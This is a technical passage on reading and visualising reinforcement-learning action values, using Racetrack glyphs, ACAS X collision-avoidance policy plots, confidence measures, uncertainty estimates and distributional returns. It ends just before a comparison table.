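A small Racetrack example shows how much the choice of slice matters. The car can only go straight along a corridor one cell wide, which runs east and ends in a wall. The road is wet as before, so one in ten attempts to brake fails. The table gives the probability of a crash when the car brakes at every step, its safest option.

| Free cells between car and wall | At rest | Speed 1 east | Speed 2 east | Speed 3 east |
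|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.001% | 1.1% | 19.8% |
| 3 | 0% | 0.01% | 2.0% | 27.1% |
| 2 | 0% | 0.1% | 10.9% | 100% |
| 1 | 0% | 1% | 19% | 100% |
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 100% | 100% |

For example, a car at speed 3 with three free cells ahead rolls 2 + 1 cells before it stops. It avoids the wall only if all three attempts to brake succeed, which happens with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. With only two free cells, it hits the wall even if every attempt succeeds.

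A map at zero velocity corresponds to the first column. The car can safely stay where it is in all five cells, so a viewer would see nothing alarming. At speed 3, no action can save the car in three of the same cells, but the zero-velocity map does not include those states.

The meaning of a glyph can also change from slice to slice. A black Chosen Action glyph means no acceleration, so at speed 3 the car coasts. At zero velocity, the car stays in the same state, where the greedy rule picks the same action again. Black patches at zero velocity mark places where the policy leaves the car stuck.

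### Policy plots for aircraft collision avoidance

Aviation engineers use maps of greedy actions for ACAS X, the intended successor to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). TCAS, which is mandatory on large passenger aircraft, warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. It follows complicated hand-written rules, whereas ACAS X uses a table of action values. For each state of an encounter, the table holds one value per possible advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the highest value (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*). Engineers compute the table by dynamic programming, which applies the Bellman equation to a known model of the aircraft, so no agent has to learn by trial and error.

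*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) plots the best advisory for a simplified version of the system. The horizontal axis is the time to a potential collision, the vertical axis is the difference in altitude, and colours mark where the system advises a climb, a descent or nothing. Both aircraft fly level in one plot, while in the other the system's own aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, which changes the shape of the regions. In some states where the climbing aircraft is below the intruder, the best advice is now to keep climbing, because there is no longer time to level off and pass underneath.

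In the plot for level flight, the alert region also has a notch where the two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and the system waits to issue an advisory. Waiting shows which aircraft will end up higher, so the system avoids an advisory it would later have to reverse. The notch would have been hard to spot in a table of millions of numbers, and it surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years because the older rules contain no such delay.

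The plots are also easy to misread, because the colour for "no alert" covers both states in which the aircraft are safely apart and states in which an alert would come too late to help. In the last five seconds before a potential collision, the system gives no alert even when the aircraft are at the same altitude, because the simplified model assumes that pilots take exactly five seconds to react.

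In *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) give an example in which a collision has a cost of 1 and an alert has a cost of 0.1. When a collision is certain either way, the expected cost is 1 for silence and 1.1 for an alert, so silence is better. Silence is also better when the aircraft are far apart, but its expected cost is then almost zero. A heat map of expected cost would distinguish the two cases. The report instead draws the aircraft's predicted path for each action over the plot, in red if the path ends in a conflict.

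That report shows four slices, each for a different pair of vertical speeds. Its model has 2.14 million states and each plot covers 441 of them, so showing them all would take about 4,850 plots.

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises turns and is even harder to show on one map. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a table with seven state variables and 120 million states. Its policy plots show the system's own aircraft from above, at the centre, and the colour at each point shows the advisory for an intruder there. The other five variables stay fixed, and changing them changes the map. The region of strong turns shrinks when there is more time before the aircraft reach the same altitude. If the previous advisory was a weak right turn, the system favours right turns, which avoids reversals.

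Julian and colleagues wanted to replace the table, which takes up over 2 gigabytes, with a 2.4-megabyte neural network, and they used the plots to compare the two. The network's first version chose a different advisory from the table in 2.02% of the table's states, or about 2.4 million. An example plot for a later version, an array of smaller networks, looked very similar to the table's. But in 10 million simulated encounters, the array had a 25% higher probability of a near mid-air collision than the table.

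After the researchers corrected one cause of error in the training data, the network's plots again matched the table's well, but the network reversed its advice in 4.35% of encounters, compared with 2.70% for the table. The remaining cause was the size of the differences between action values. Before ACAS Xu picks an advisory, it lowers the values of some actions, for instance to avoid ending a strong turn too early. The training method had widened the gap between the best action and the others, so these adjustments changed the network's choice less often than the table's. A plot of greedy actions cannot show this gap, but a plot drawn after the adjustments did show the difference in choices. Training that accounted for the adjustments reduced reversals to 3.14% and near collisions to slightly below the table's level.

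These plots show one decision per state, but safety depends on a sequence of decisions. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from collisions to find out whether an encounter could lead to one. Even assuming perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight and an aircraft that follows each advisory at once, they found cases in which the prototype networks led to a collision. A version of the system that rounds its inputs proved safe only under stricter limits on the aircraft's own speed, a variable that a policy plot holds fixed.

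For small systems, a program can check every state without anyone looking at plots. Christensen and colleagues did this for HCAS, a simplified open-source system related to ACAS Xu that fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second. It still has about 2.15 million states, or 1,640 plots. Their program compares the network's advisory with the table's in every state and stores a correction wherever they differ. This guarantees agreement at the grid points, but it needs a table that engineers already accept as correct. Their most compact networks learn only which advisory is best, not the action values. A map of greedy actions would still work for such a network, but Q-Glyphs would not, because they need the action values.

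### Stacking several policies

One training run can produce many policies, and engineers often have to choose among them. The glyph tool shows a policy ensemble by stacking: each policy has its own layer of glyphs, and the layers float above the track, so the glyphs for one state form a small tower. Groß and colleagues describe three kinds of ensemble:

- Train: the same policy at different stages of training, with later stages higher in the stack
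- Hyper: policies that differ in a training setting, such as the discount factor, in order of that setting
- Cross: policies that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the chance events in training, in order of the seed

More training can make a policy worse, so the top layer is not necessarily the best policy. The user can sort the layers by a score instead, or hide some of them.

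Policies for the same task often have similar action values, so neighbouring glyphs in a tower have nearly the same colours and merge into one shape. This problem affects Q-Glyphs most. To reduce it, the tool uses *ambient occlusion*, a computer graphics technique that darkens narrow gaps between objects, as if less light reached them. The dark lines separate the layers but don't show how much the values differ.

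Stacking also forces the user to look at the track from an angle, because the top layer covers the others when seen from directly above. At a tilt of 45 degrees, a round glyph looks like an oval 71% as high as it is wide, so spikes that point towards or away from the viewer look shorter than equal spikes that point sideways. The tilt doesn't affect the colours, which is a good reason for the Q-Glyph to show each value by colour as well as by spike length.

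The layers of a Hyper ensemble are harder to compare, because the discount factor changes the values even if the car drives the same route. A goal reached on the thirtieth step is worth about 75 with a discount factor of 0.99 and 23 with 0.95, so the second policy's glyph would have shorter spikes and paler colours even if the policy drove equally well.

### Three demonstrations

Groß and colleagues, who made the tool, work through three examples of how a certification engineer could use it. These are demonstrations rather than tests, because they chose the cases themselves and do not check their conclusions against the policies' measured goal or crash rates.

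In the first case, Groß and colleagues choose between two stages of a training run on Maze. The stack holds the final policy and a copy from 70% of the way through training, with Chosen Action glyphs for cars at rest. In several places, mostly towards the bottom of the map, the earlier policy steers towards the goal while the final one stands still. The Q-Glyphs show that the values there changed only slightly, but enough to rank the wrong action first. They conclude that the earlier policy is the better choice.

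The map gives good reason to distrust the final policy, since a car that stands still never arrives. It is weaker evidence for trusting the earlier policy, because this slice contains no states in which the car is moving. In an ordinary run, the car is at rest on the start line but crosses most other cells at speed. The earlier policy could therefore be better than the final one at setting off but worse at braking.

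The second demonstration is a search for the best discount factor on Maze. The lowest value at which the agent learns anything is 0.65, and even then it finds the goal only from the two columns x = 1 and x = 2. This fits how discounting works, since at 0.65 a goal thirty steps away is worth less than a thousandth of a point. In most other regions of the map, discount factors below 0.95 or above 0.99 lead to bad behaviour, while 0.95 and 0.99 look equally good at first.

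To choose between the two policies, Groß and colleagues examine two neighbouring cells in a dead end, again with the car at rest. The chosen action leads out of the dead end, but the Q-Glyphs show barely any difference among the values of the other accelerations, so the agent may have learned little beyond avoiding the crash. Groß and colleagues settle on a discount factor of 0.99 but do not explain why these two cells are evidence against 0.95. The discount factor itself changes the spacing of the values, so simulating both policies would compare them more fairly than their glyphs do.

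The third demonstration compares two random seeds on the River map, which has several goals. With the first seed, the agent happened to find the goal in the upper left first, and it still heads there when another goal is closer. From the middle and the right of the map, it starts by driving backwards. With the second seed, the agent generally drives to the nearest goal, but it stands still in the areas shown in black. Two traces from the same starting state confirm that the policies take different routes. The map shows that the first policy needs to learn about the other goals and the second needs to learn to start moving from the black areas, whereas an average score could only rank the two.

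## What in the display counts as confidence or indecision?

Groß and colleagues assume that an action value measures the policy's confidence in that action. On that assumption, long outward spikes in a Q-Glyph show a confident policy and short ones a hesitant policy. But a value can be low for reasons unrelated to confidence. For example, discounting alone makes the spikes grow as the car approaches the goal, even if the best action was equally clear throughout.

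Confidence in one option also usually limits confidence in the others. A driver who is 90% sure that the left road is correct can be at most 10% sure of the right road. Action values have no such limit, so they can all be 90 at once.

Confidence could mean good prospects, a clear lead for the best action, or reliable estimates. A Q-Glyph shows the prospects through the value of the best action, and the lead through the differences between that value and the others. It does not show how reliable the estimates are.

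### Four ways to measure the lead

Several measures reduce the differences between a state's action values to one number:

- **Action gap:** the highest value minus the second-highest
- **Criticality:** the highest value minus the mean of all the values
- **Value range:** the highest value minus the lowest
- **Softmax entropy:** how evenly the actions share a total probability of 1, after a formula called softmax has turned their values into probabilities

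Softmax gives action i the probability

pᵢ = exp(qᵢ / τ) / Σ exp(qⱼ / τ)

where qᵢ is its value and the sum covers all the actions. The *temperature* τ sets how much a difference in value matters. The entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Dividing it by the logarithm of the number of actions gives a score between 0, when one action has all the probability, and 1, when all actions are equally probable.

The table shows the measures for four hypothetical states with four actions each. Rewards lie between −100 and 100, the temperature is 10, and the action values are assumed to be correct.

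| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | 90, 88, 87, 86 | −90, −92, −93, −94 | 90, 88, −100, −100 | 90, −100, −100, −100 |
| Highest value | 90 | −90 | 90 | 90 |
| Action gap | 2 | 2 | 2 | 190 |
| Criticality | 2.25 | 2.25 | 95.5 | 142.5 |
| Value range | 4 | 4 | 190 | 190 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

A and B score the same on all four measures because each value in B is 180 points lower than its counterpart in A. Whatever the car does, it is safe in A and almost certain to crash in B. Only the highest value distinguishes the two, so a display of indecision has to show that value as well.

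State C looks as undecided as A if the viewer considers only the action gap. The choice between its two best actions hardly matters, but the other two actions crash the car. Criticality shows this danger, since picking an action at random would lose 95.5 points on average. The value range also shows it but does not distinguish C from D, where only one action is safe.

An inspector can therefore choose a measure according to the question:

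- How good are the car's prospects? Use the highest value.
- Could a small error in the estimates change the choice? Use the action gap.
- How much would a random action cost on average? Use criticality.
- How much would the worst action cost? Use the value range.
- How many actions are nearly as good as the best? Use softmax entropy.

The entropy score is the hardest to interpret because it depends on the temperature τ. At τ = 1, the score for A falls from 0.99 to 0.43, and at τ = 100, the score for D rises from 0 to 0.69. Q-learning provides no basis for choosing the temperature, since the greedy rule does not use one.

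Criticality and the value range are sensitive to outliers. In the example state from the section on glyphs, which has nine actions and an impossible estimate of −1500 for west, the criticality is 233. Clamping that estimate to −100 reduces the criticality to 77, while the action gap stays at 5.

The Directional Aggregation glyph, which Groß and colleagues designed to show how certain a decision is, matches none of these measures. If the actions are north, east, south and west, in that order, the drop for C is about 1.4 times as long as the drop for D, because C's two good actions add together. The glyph therefore makes the policy look more certain in C, where two actions are almost tied, than in D.

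*IxDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) presents a toolkit that treats such questions separately. At each step of a run, it scores several aspects of an agent's competence between −1 and 1. "Value" is the expected return, rescaled across all recorded steps. "Confidence" is 1 minus twice the normalised entropy of the policy's action probabilities. With the softmax probabilities from the table, confidence would be −0.98 for A and B, 0.01 for C and 1 for D.

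Sequeira and Gervasio's "Riskiness" score is ideally based on the value range. Their experiments use a learning method that outputs action probabilities instead of action values, so they substitute the difference between the two highest probabilities. For the softmax probabilities in the table, this substitute gives 1 for D, −0.80 for C and −0.89 for A. C then looks almost as harmless as A, although half of C's actions crash the car.

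### Critical states

Criticality can also help people find the states worth examining. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) propose showing users how a robot acts in the few states where its choice matters most. For example, whether a self-driving car speeds up or slows down slightly matters little on an empty motorway but a great deal when the car in front brakes hard.

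They define such *critical states* in two ways. In the value version, a state is critical if its criticality exceeds a threshold t:

max Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a) > t

In the entropy version, a state is critical if the entropy of the policy's action probabilities is below a threshold, which means the policy strongly favours a few actions.

The entropy version works only if the policy acts randomly where the choice of action is unimportant. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not reward this randomness, and Huang and colleagues note that it may produce an almost deterministic policy, for which every state is critical. A greedy Q-learning policy has zero entropy everywhere, so all 73,326 states of the Maze map would count as critical.

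Huang and colleagues therefore trained their policies with *soft actor-critic*, a method that rewards the policy for acting as randomly as it can without losing much reward. The method also learns action values, so they could try both versions. They found the value version more reliable, because a policy may exploit features of its environment, such as action clipping, to raise its entropy. For example, if the environment reduces every steering command above 1 to exactly 1, a policy can raise its entropy by choosing at random between 1 and 5 without changing how it steers.

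With a threshold of 50, C and D are critical and A and B are not. A list of critical states therefore shows important decisions but leaves out states like B, because no action there can save the car.

Mishra and colleagues use the same formula in PolicyExplainer, which charts states in order of criticality. A coloured box beside each state shows its value on a scale from very low to very high, so a viewer could tell A from B.

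Users can also compare the policy's critical states with their own judgement, an idea that Huang and colleagues tested in user studies. If a car's policy doesn't treat stopping at a red light as critical, it has failed to learn something basic about driving. If it treats slowing down as critical even with plenty of space ahead, it has also learned the task incorrectly, though this mistake is less dangerous.

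### Does the size of a gap mean anything?

The threshold t is a problem because the scale of the rewards is arbitrary. If an engineer multiplies every reward by 10, every correct action value is also multiplied by 10. State C becomes (900, 880, −1000, −1000), with an action gap of 20 and a criticality of 955, but the best policy stays the same. Softmax entropy also changes unless the engineer multiplies the temperature by 10. If the temperature is unchanged, the entropy for state A falls from 0.99 to 0.43.

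In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) want a short test, like a driving test, of whether a robot's behaviour is optimal under a person's reward function. They reject comparing the robot's critical states with the person's because infinitely many reward functions lead to the same policy, so the differences between action values can be arbitrarily large. Someone would have to tune one threshold for the robot's critical states and another for the person's.

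Brown and colleagues instead find the critical states under the person's own reward function and ask only which action the robot would take in each. In their grid-world experiments, even this version needed a carefully tuned threshold and many more questions than the alternatives. Many of the questions were redundant because different states were critical for similar reasons.

One response is to normalise the values. Dividing them by the reward range, 200 here, gives C a criticality of 0.48, and multiplying all the rewards by 10 first doesn't change the result. The clamped scale in the glyph tool works similarly, since it divides by the largest reward.

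However, the same policy can also be optimal under rewards that are not multiples of each other. If the road is dry and the crash reward changes from −100 to −1,000, a policy that already avoids every avoidable crash remains optimal. The values in state A also stay the same, because none of its actions leads to a crash. But the reward range grows from 200 to 1,100, so A's normalised criticality falls from 0.011 to 0.002.

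For a mathematical proof, Brown and colleagues rescale rewards so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. In Racetrack, this would make the goal worth 1, a crash 0 and every other step 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.99, driving in circles for ever would then have a return of 0.5 / 0.01 = 50, far more than reaching the goal. Shifting all rewards by the same amount is harmless when every run lasts equally long, but Racetrack runs vary in length because they end at the goal or in a crash. A display for Racetrack should therefore divide the values without shifting the rewards.

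Normalising each state separately can also make equal action gaps look different. If the lowest value in each state becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, a gap of 2 points becomes 0.5 in A and about 0.01 in C. A, the harmless state, then seems to have a much clearer best action than C.

Translating a gap between action values into consequences is more useful. With a goal reward of 100, a crash reward of −100 and a discount factor of 0.99, losing 2 points from a value of 90 could mean reaching the goal about two steps later or adding about one percentage point of crash risk. An engineer can decide whether either loss is acceptable, but can't tell from the gap alone which one it is.

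### The training method and the time step

Some training methods also widen the action gap deliberately, because when the gap is small, a small estimation error can make the greedy rule choose the wrong action. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) presents training rules that widen the gap while keeping at least one optimal action optimal, and reports that they considerably improved performance in experiments. *Advantage learning*, one technique for widening the gap, lowers the values of the inferior actions and leaves the best action's value unchanged, according to *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* (2022). A parameter α between 0 and 1 controls the strength of the effect.

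If the training converges exactly, the gap between each action's value and the best action's value grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − α). With α = 0.9, state A would change from (90, 88, 87, 86) to (90, 70, 60, 50). The policy is the same, but the choice looks much clearer in its Q-Glyph. The lower three numbers are no longer estimates of the return, so the engineer cannot translate them into lost steps or crash risk. Before comparing the glyphs of two policies, a viewer needs to know whether the same training rule produced both.

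Shortening the time step has the opposite effect. Suppose a car loses 10 points for steering the wrong way for a full second. If the policy chooses a new action ten times per second, it can correct a wrong choice after a tenth of a second, so the car loses only about 1 point. With a hundred choices per second, it loses about 0.1 points. The action gaps shrink even though the road and the car are the same.

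Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, prove this for systems that change smoothly over time, building on an informal argument that Baird made in 1994. For a time step of length δt, the action value is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) · δt + γ^δt · V(s′)

where r is the reward per unit of time and V(s′) is the value of the next state. As the step gets shorter, the reward collected during it approaches zero, the discount approaches 1, and the next state approaches the present one. Every action value therefore approaches V(s), the value of the present state, and the differences shrink roughly in proportion to δt. In the limit, the action values contain no information about which action is best.

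An approximate network's ranking of actions becomes unreliable before that limit. If its errors are around 1 point and the true gaps are around 0.1, the errors mostly determine which action ranks first. Standard deep Q-learning performed badly with short time steps in experiments by Tallec and colleagues.

Tallec and colleagues address this by learning the *advantage* per unit of time, (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / δt, which doesn't vanish as the steps get shorter. For the car above, steering the wrong way has an advantage of about −10 points per second at any step length. Dividing an existing network's gaps by δt would put them on the same scale but would not make them more reliable. With a step of a hundredth of a second, an error of 1 point would become 100 points per second. They therefore train a network to output the advantage directly.

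The proof assumes that a small change in state causes only a small change in value. This may not hold at the last moment when braking can still prevent a crash, because even a very short delay may then be fatal. With short time steps, a map of action gaps might therefore show a thin line of critical states, where a crash is about to become unavoidable, and small gaps everywhere before it. The car can reach that line through many small mistakes, none of which would stand out on the map.

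Racetrack has a fixed time step, so this does not affect comparisons between Racetrack policies. It would matter if an engineer used the same glyphs to compare two controllers for a real vehicle, one choosing an action ten times per second and the other a hundred times.

### A preference is not a reliable estimate

The four example states had correct action values. In a real network, a value of 90 may be based on thousands of similar experiences or none, and the Q-Glyph looks the same in both cases.

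*Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance in the environment, such as the one-in-ten risk that an acceleration fails on the wet road. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more experience can reduce it. An action gap is a difference between estimates and measures neither kind of uncertainty. It can be large even when the estimates are little better than guesses.

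A common way to measure epistemic uncertainty is to train several value networks on the same data from different random starting weights, then compute the variance of their outputs for each action. Training moves the outputs towards the same value where there is plenty of relevant data, but where there is little, the outputs still depend on the starting weights and so differ more.

Suppose that five networks estimate the values of two actions as follows:

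| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | Network 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 90 | 91 | 89 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| North | 99 | 70 | 97 | 78 | 96 | 88 |

A glyph of the mean values would show east slightly ahead, but three of the five networks give north the highest value. The value of north is uncertain because the networks' estimates for it vary by almost 30 points, while their estimates for east are similar.

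Networks can also give the same action different values but still rank the same action highest. If three networks give east the values 90, 60 and 30 and north the values 40, 10 and −20, each action's value varies by 60 points, but east leads by 50 points in all three. To find out whether the preference is reliable, an engineer has to compute the gap between the two actions within each network and then compare the gaps.

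Disagreement among the glyph tool's stacked policies, which were trained with different random seeds, is an imperfect measure of this uncertainty, because each policy explored the track separately and may have learned a different route. Agreement doesn't prove that the values are accurate either, because networks trained with the same method can share its errors, such as a tendency to overestimate values.

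### Estimating disagreement with a single model

Training and running many networks takes a lot of computation. *Random network distillation* needs less. It trains one network to copy the outputs of a fixed network with random weights, using the available data. A large copying error suggests that a state is unfamiliar. But the error concerns only the present state and action. A familiar state can still have a very uncertain value if the policy is about to drive from there into an unexplored part of the track.

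Universal Value-Function Uncertainties (UVU), the method of Zanger and colleagues, takes the future into account. It also starts with a fixed random network, g, but treats its outputs as the action values of an invented task. The reward in that task is

r = g(s, a) − γ · g(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that the policy takes in the next state s′. This choice of reward makes g the correct value function of the invented task. A second network, u, then tries to learn the values from these rewards. If the data cover everything the policy would do, u can recover g. Otherwise an error remains, and its square, (u − g)², is the measure of uncertainty.

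Zanger and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of states in which the data contain only action "a", while the policy under evaluation chooses the untried action "b" in the third state. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that g is 0.8 for "b" in the third state and that u still has its random starting value of 0.1 there. The error is 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7. The second state's value depends on this estimate, so with their discount factor of 0.7 its error is 0.7 × (−0.7) = −0.49, and the first state's error is −0.34. The values of both earlier states are uncertain because of the untried action in the third, even though the data contain action "a" in both. With a discount factor of 0.99, about 90% of the error would remain ten steps earlier.

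Zanger and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks, half the expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble of independently initialised value networks. Real networks have finite width, so the team also tested the method in a grid world with four coloured doors. An agent had to open the door of a given colour, but its training data came from a policy that systematically failed in some situations, such as when the door was in the north wall. Before each run, the agent could reject some of the colours. A good estimate of uncertainty should lead it to reject the tasks it had not learned to do.

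On the largest grids, agents that rejected colours at random had an average return of 3.39. Ensembles of 3, 15 and 35 networks achieved 4.64, 6.09 and 6.53, and UVU achieved 6.72. The 90% confidence intervals of UVU and the largest ensemble overlap, so the two performed about equally well. Basic random network distillation achieved 2.25, which is worse than random rejection. Most of the tasks appeared in the data, so unfamiliarity was a poor guide to which ones the agent could do.

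The experiment shows that UVU can rank tasks by uncertainty, but not that its uncertainty values would work as error bars on a glyph. In the idealised theory, the variance depends on the data, the policy, the discount factor and the design of the networks, but not on the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by 10 would therefore make the action gaps ten times larger and leave the measured uncertainty unchanged. An engineer would have to check the uncertainty against actual errors before drawing it in units of reward.

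### What a glyph would need to show both

A Q-Glyph that showed both preference and uncertainty would need at least two numbers per action, an estimated value and its spread, or 18 in Racetrack. It would also need to indicate how reliable the choice is, because separate spreads do not show whether the networks' errors are correlated across actions. One option is to show the share of networks that rank each action first, which in the five-network example would be 40% for east and 60% for north. The tool could draw its grid pattern on both spikes in those proportions, instead of only on the greedy action.

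The spread could appear as an error bar, a thin line across the tip of each spike. In the example, the standard deviation for north is about 13 points. With the proportions assumed earlier, that is about 3 pixels in a Q-Glyph 200 pixels wide and less than one pixel in a glyph 40 pixels wide. Error bars would therefore suit a close-up of a few states but not a map of the whole track.

Colour would be easier to see on a map, but using it to show uncertainty instead of value would remove the cue that helps viewers read spikes in a tilted stack. Fading the uncertain spikes would make the least reliable estimates the hardest to notice, and a tool for finding weaknesses should make them stand out. The tool should also compute the spread of the estimates before clamping them, since −150 and −1500 would otherwise be clamped to the same value and appear to agree perfectly.

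## How much of the danger can action values show?

Low action values reveal states in which every action is bad. In the one-cell-wide corridor described earlier, a car at speed 3 with two free cells before the wall will crash whatever it does. With a crash reward of −100 and a discount factor of 0.99, braking has a value of −99.1 and the other eight actions have −100, so all eight spikes of the Q-Glyph point inward at almost full length. The engineer has to look further back to find the last state in which braking would have prevented the crash.

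Low values also reveal states where one step to the side is disastrous, such as the tight corner in the first section. Even if the policy chooses correctly there every time, the glyph still shows that a slip or a steering fault would end the run.

These warnings cover only dangers the network has learned. If a greedy policy chooses a fatal action when a safe one was available, its network must have valued the fatal action at least as highly, and the glyph shows the same error. The viewer may notice the error one step later, if an action valued at 80 leads to a state whose nine values are all close to −100.

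### What an expected value hides

When the next step at the tight corner is slippery, accelerating north has a value of 81.5. On a dry, open road, a car that is certain to reach the goal on its 21st step has a value of 81.8. The first car has a 10% chance of crashing and the second has none, but their spikes are almost the same length.

An action value is an average over possible outcomes, so it cannot separate a moderate outcome from a mixture of very good and very bad ones. An action that is certain to return 40 has the same value as one that returns 100 with probability 0.7 and −100 with probability 0.3:

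0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−100) = 40

The Q-Glyph of Groß and colleagues draws both as outward spikes with the same length and colour.

The greedy rule doesn't account for the difference either. Suppose the discount factor is 0.95 and a safe route reaches the goal on the 19th step, which gives it a value of 100 × 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 39.7. A shortcut reaches the goal on the next step with probability 0.7 and otherwise crashes, so its value is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40. The policy takes the shortcut, which has a 30% risk of a crash, for a gain of 0.3 points. Its values are correct, and its choice is optimal for these rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, the safe route would be worth 83.5 and the policy would take it. Doubling the crash penalty would also change the choice, by lowering the shortcut's value to 10.

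### Distant crashes and missing penalties

Discounting makes a crash count for less the further away it is. The table shows how much a loss of 100 counts when it is twenty steps away. The last column adds an immediate reward of 10, which a delivery vehicle might receive for dropping off a parcel before it crashes.

| Discount factor | Loss of 100 in twenty steps | Reward of 10 now, then the loss |
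|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −82 | −72 |
| 0.95 | −36 | −26 |
| 0.65 | −0.02 | 9.98 |

With a discount factor of 0.65, an action that leads to a certain crash looks mildly attractive. Without the early reward, its spike would be too short to see, as would that of an action that leaves the car standing still for ever. A viewer who doesn't know the discount factor can't tell how far ahead the display gives warning.

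The display cannot show a danger that the reward leaves out. Suppose a pedestrian crossing lies on the fastest route and the designer gave no penalty for driving over it at speed. The policy would learn to do so, and the glyphs would show long outward spikes towards the crossing. More training would not reveal the problem, because the values would only become more accurate estimates of a return that ignores the danger to pedestrians.

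### Drawing the whole distribution

*Distributional reinforcement learning* estimates the full range of possible returns and their probabilities. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines the random return Z of an action by an equation that resembles Bellman's:

Z(s, a) = R + γ · Z(s′, a′)

The reward R, the next state s′ and the next action a′ can all be random. The equals sign means that both sides have the same probability distribution. The ordinary action value is the mean of Z.

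Many methods store the distribution as *quantiles*, the returns below which a given share of outcomes falls. With ten evenly spaced quantiles, the certain return of 40 becomes ten values of 40, while the gamble becomes three values of −100 and seven of 100. A display could draw each action's ten values as dots. It could also show the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average return over the worst outcomes. For the worst tenth, CVaR is 40 for the certain action and −100 for the gamble.

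*Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2022) plots, for each test environment, the learned return distributions of the actions in one state where the next decision matters. The environments deliberately include risky situations whose outcomes fall into several separate clusters, and the learned distributions preserve these clusters. However, the learned and true distributions were compared only by eye.

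The same plots also show each action's expected return, its risk, and a utility that combines them. A parameter, α, sets the trade-off between expected return and risk, so a viewer can see when a more cautious setting would change the choice. These summary numbers are easier to read than a full distribution, but the utility depends on the chosen α as well as on the environment.

Nine actions with ten quantiles each give 90 numbers per state, which is too many for a map cell but manageable in a panel that opens when the user clicks a glyph. Ten quantiles can also miss a rare crash. They are usually spaced at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, so a crash with a probability of 1% lies below the lowest one and would not show up even if every quantile were exact. Reaching the 1% level takes about 50 quantiles.

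Rare outcomes matter especially in safety problems, where costs seldom occur. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) therefore uses quantiles for both reward and cost. To counteract the optimism that arises during training, the method drops some of the highest reward and lowest cost quantiles. A plot of the result would lean towards pessimism by design, so viewers should know that these quantiles were dropped.

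### Subtracting the uncertainty

Another remedy is to lower each value by a multiple of its uncertainty. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents that don't know the reward and have to infer it from an expert's behaviour. The method learns a mean and a standard deviation for each action value, and the correlations between values, then derives a range of plausible rewards from them.

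A small grid world with a goal in the top right corner illustrates the idea. The learner knows the reward of every tile except the one in the middle of the right-hand column. Before seeing any demonstration, it assumes that tile's reward has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. It then watches a single expert demonstration, which is consistent with both an expert who would cross the tile and one who would avoid it.

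An agent in the bottom right corner can go up through the unknown tile or take the longer route to the left. If it uses the mean of the plausible rewards, going up has a value of 8.0 and going left has a value of 5.2, so it goes up. If it uses the mean minus two standard deviations instead, the value of going up drops to 2.7 and the agent goes left.

A glyph could show both numbers by drawing a dark spike for the cautious value inside a pale one for the mean. The viewer would also need to know how many standard deviations were subtracted from the mean to get the cautious value. In this example, each standard deviation takes about 2.65 points off the value of going up. If the value of going left stays at 5.2, the agent would still cross the tile with one standard deviation subtracted, but would go left with slightly more than one.

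Moves in this grid world always succeed, so all the uncertainty comes from what the learner doesn't know about the reward. The remedy therefore doesn't reveal the risk in the gamble described earlier. With enough training data, the estimates of the gamble's value would agree on about 40, so the cautious value would also be about 40. Subtracting twice the standard deviation of the returns would reveal the risk, but the result would be about −143, which is worse than any possible outcome. CVaR always stays within the range of possible returns.

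Uncertainty is also a poor measure of danger. According to *BCPPO* (2026), which describes a training method that uses several cost estimates, disagreement among the estimates does not prove that an action is unsafe. Unfamiliarity can be misleading too. In Bajgar and colleagues' larger experiment, the expert's demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 tiles in each of 100 random grid worlds. The truly best policy did not avoid unfamiliar tiles, so it scored only −4.1 in the worst tenth of the plausible rewards, on a scale where 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is that of the best policy.

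In the same experiment, Bajgar and colleagues compared policies that maximised the mean return with more cautious policies that maximised CVaR. Under their method, caution brought little benefit. The cautious policies scored 49.7 in the worst tenth, compared with 49.0 for the others, a difference well within the statistical error. Their return under the true rewards was lower, at 66.9 compared with 70.8.

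### A separate estimate of danger

A *safety critic* estimates future harm separately, without changing the reward. The designer assigns a cost to each unsafe event, such as 1 for a crash, and the critic learns the expected total cost of each action the way Q-learning learns expected reward. If a crash ends the run and later costs are not discounted, this expected total is the probability of a crash.

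The next table compares the remedies on three actions with the same action value. The first two are the certain return of 40 and the gamble. The third is unfamiliar, and several networks' estimates of its value have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20.

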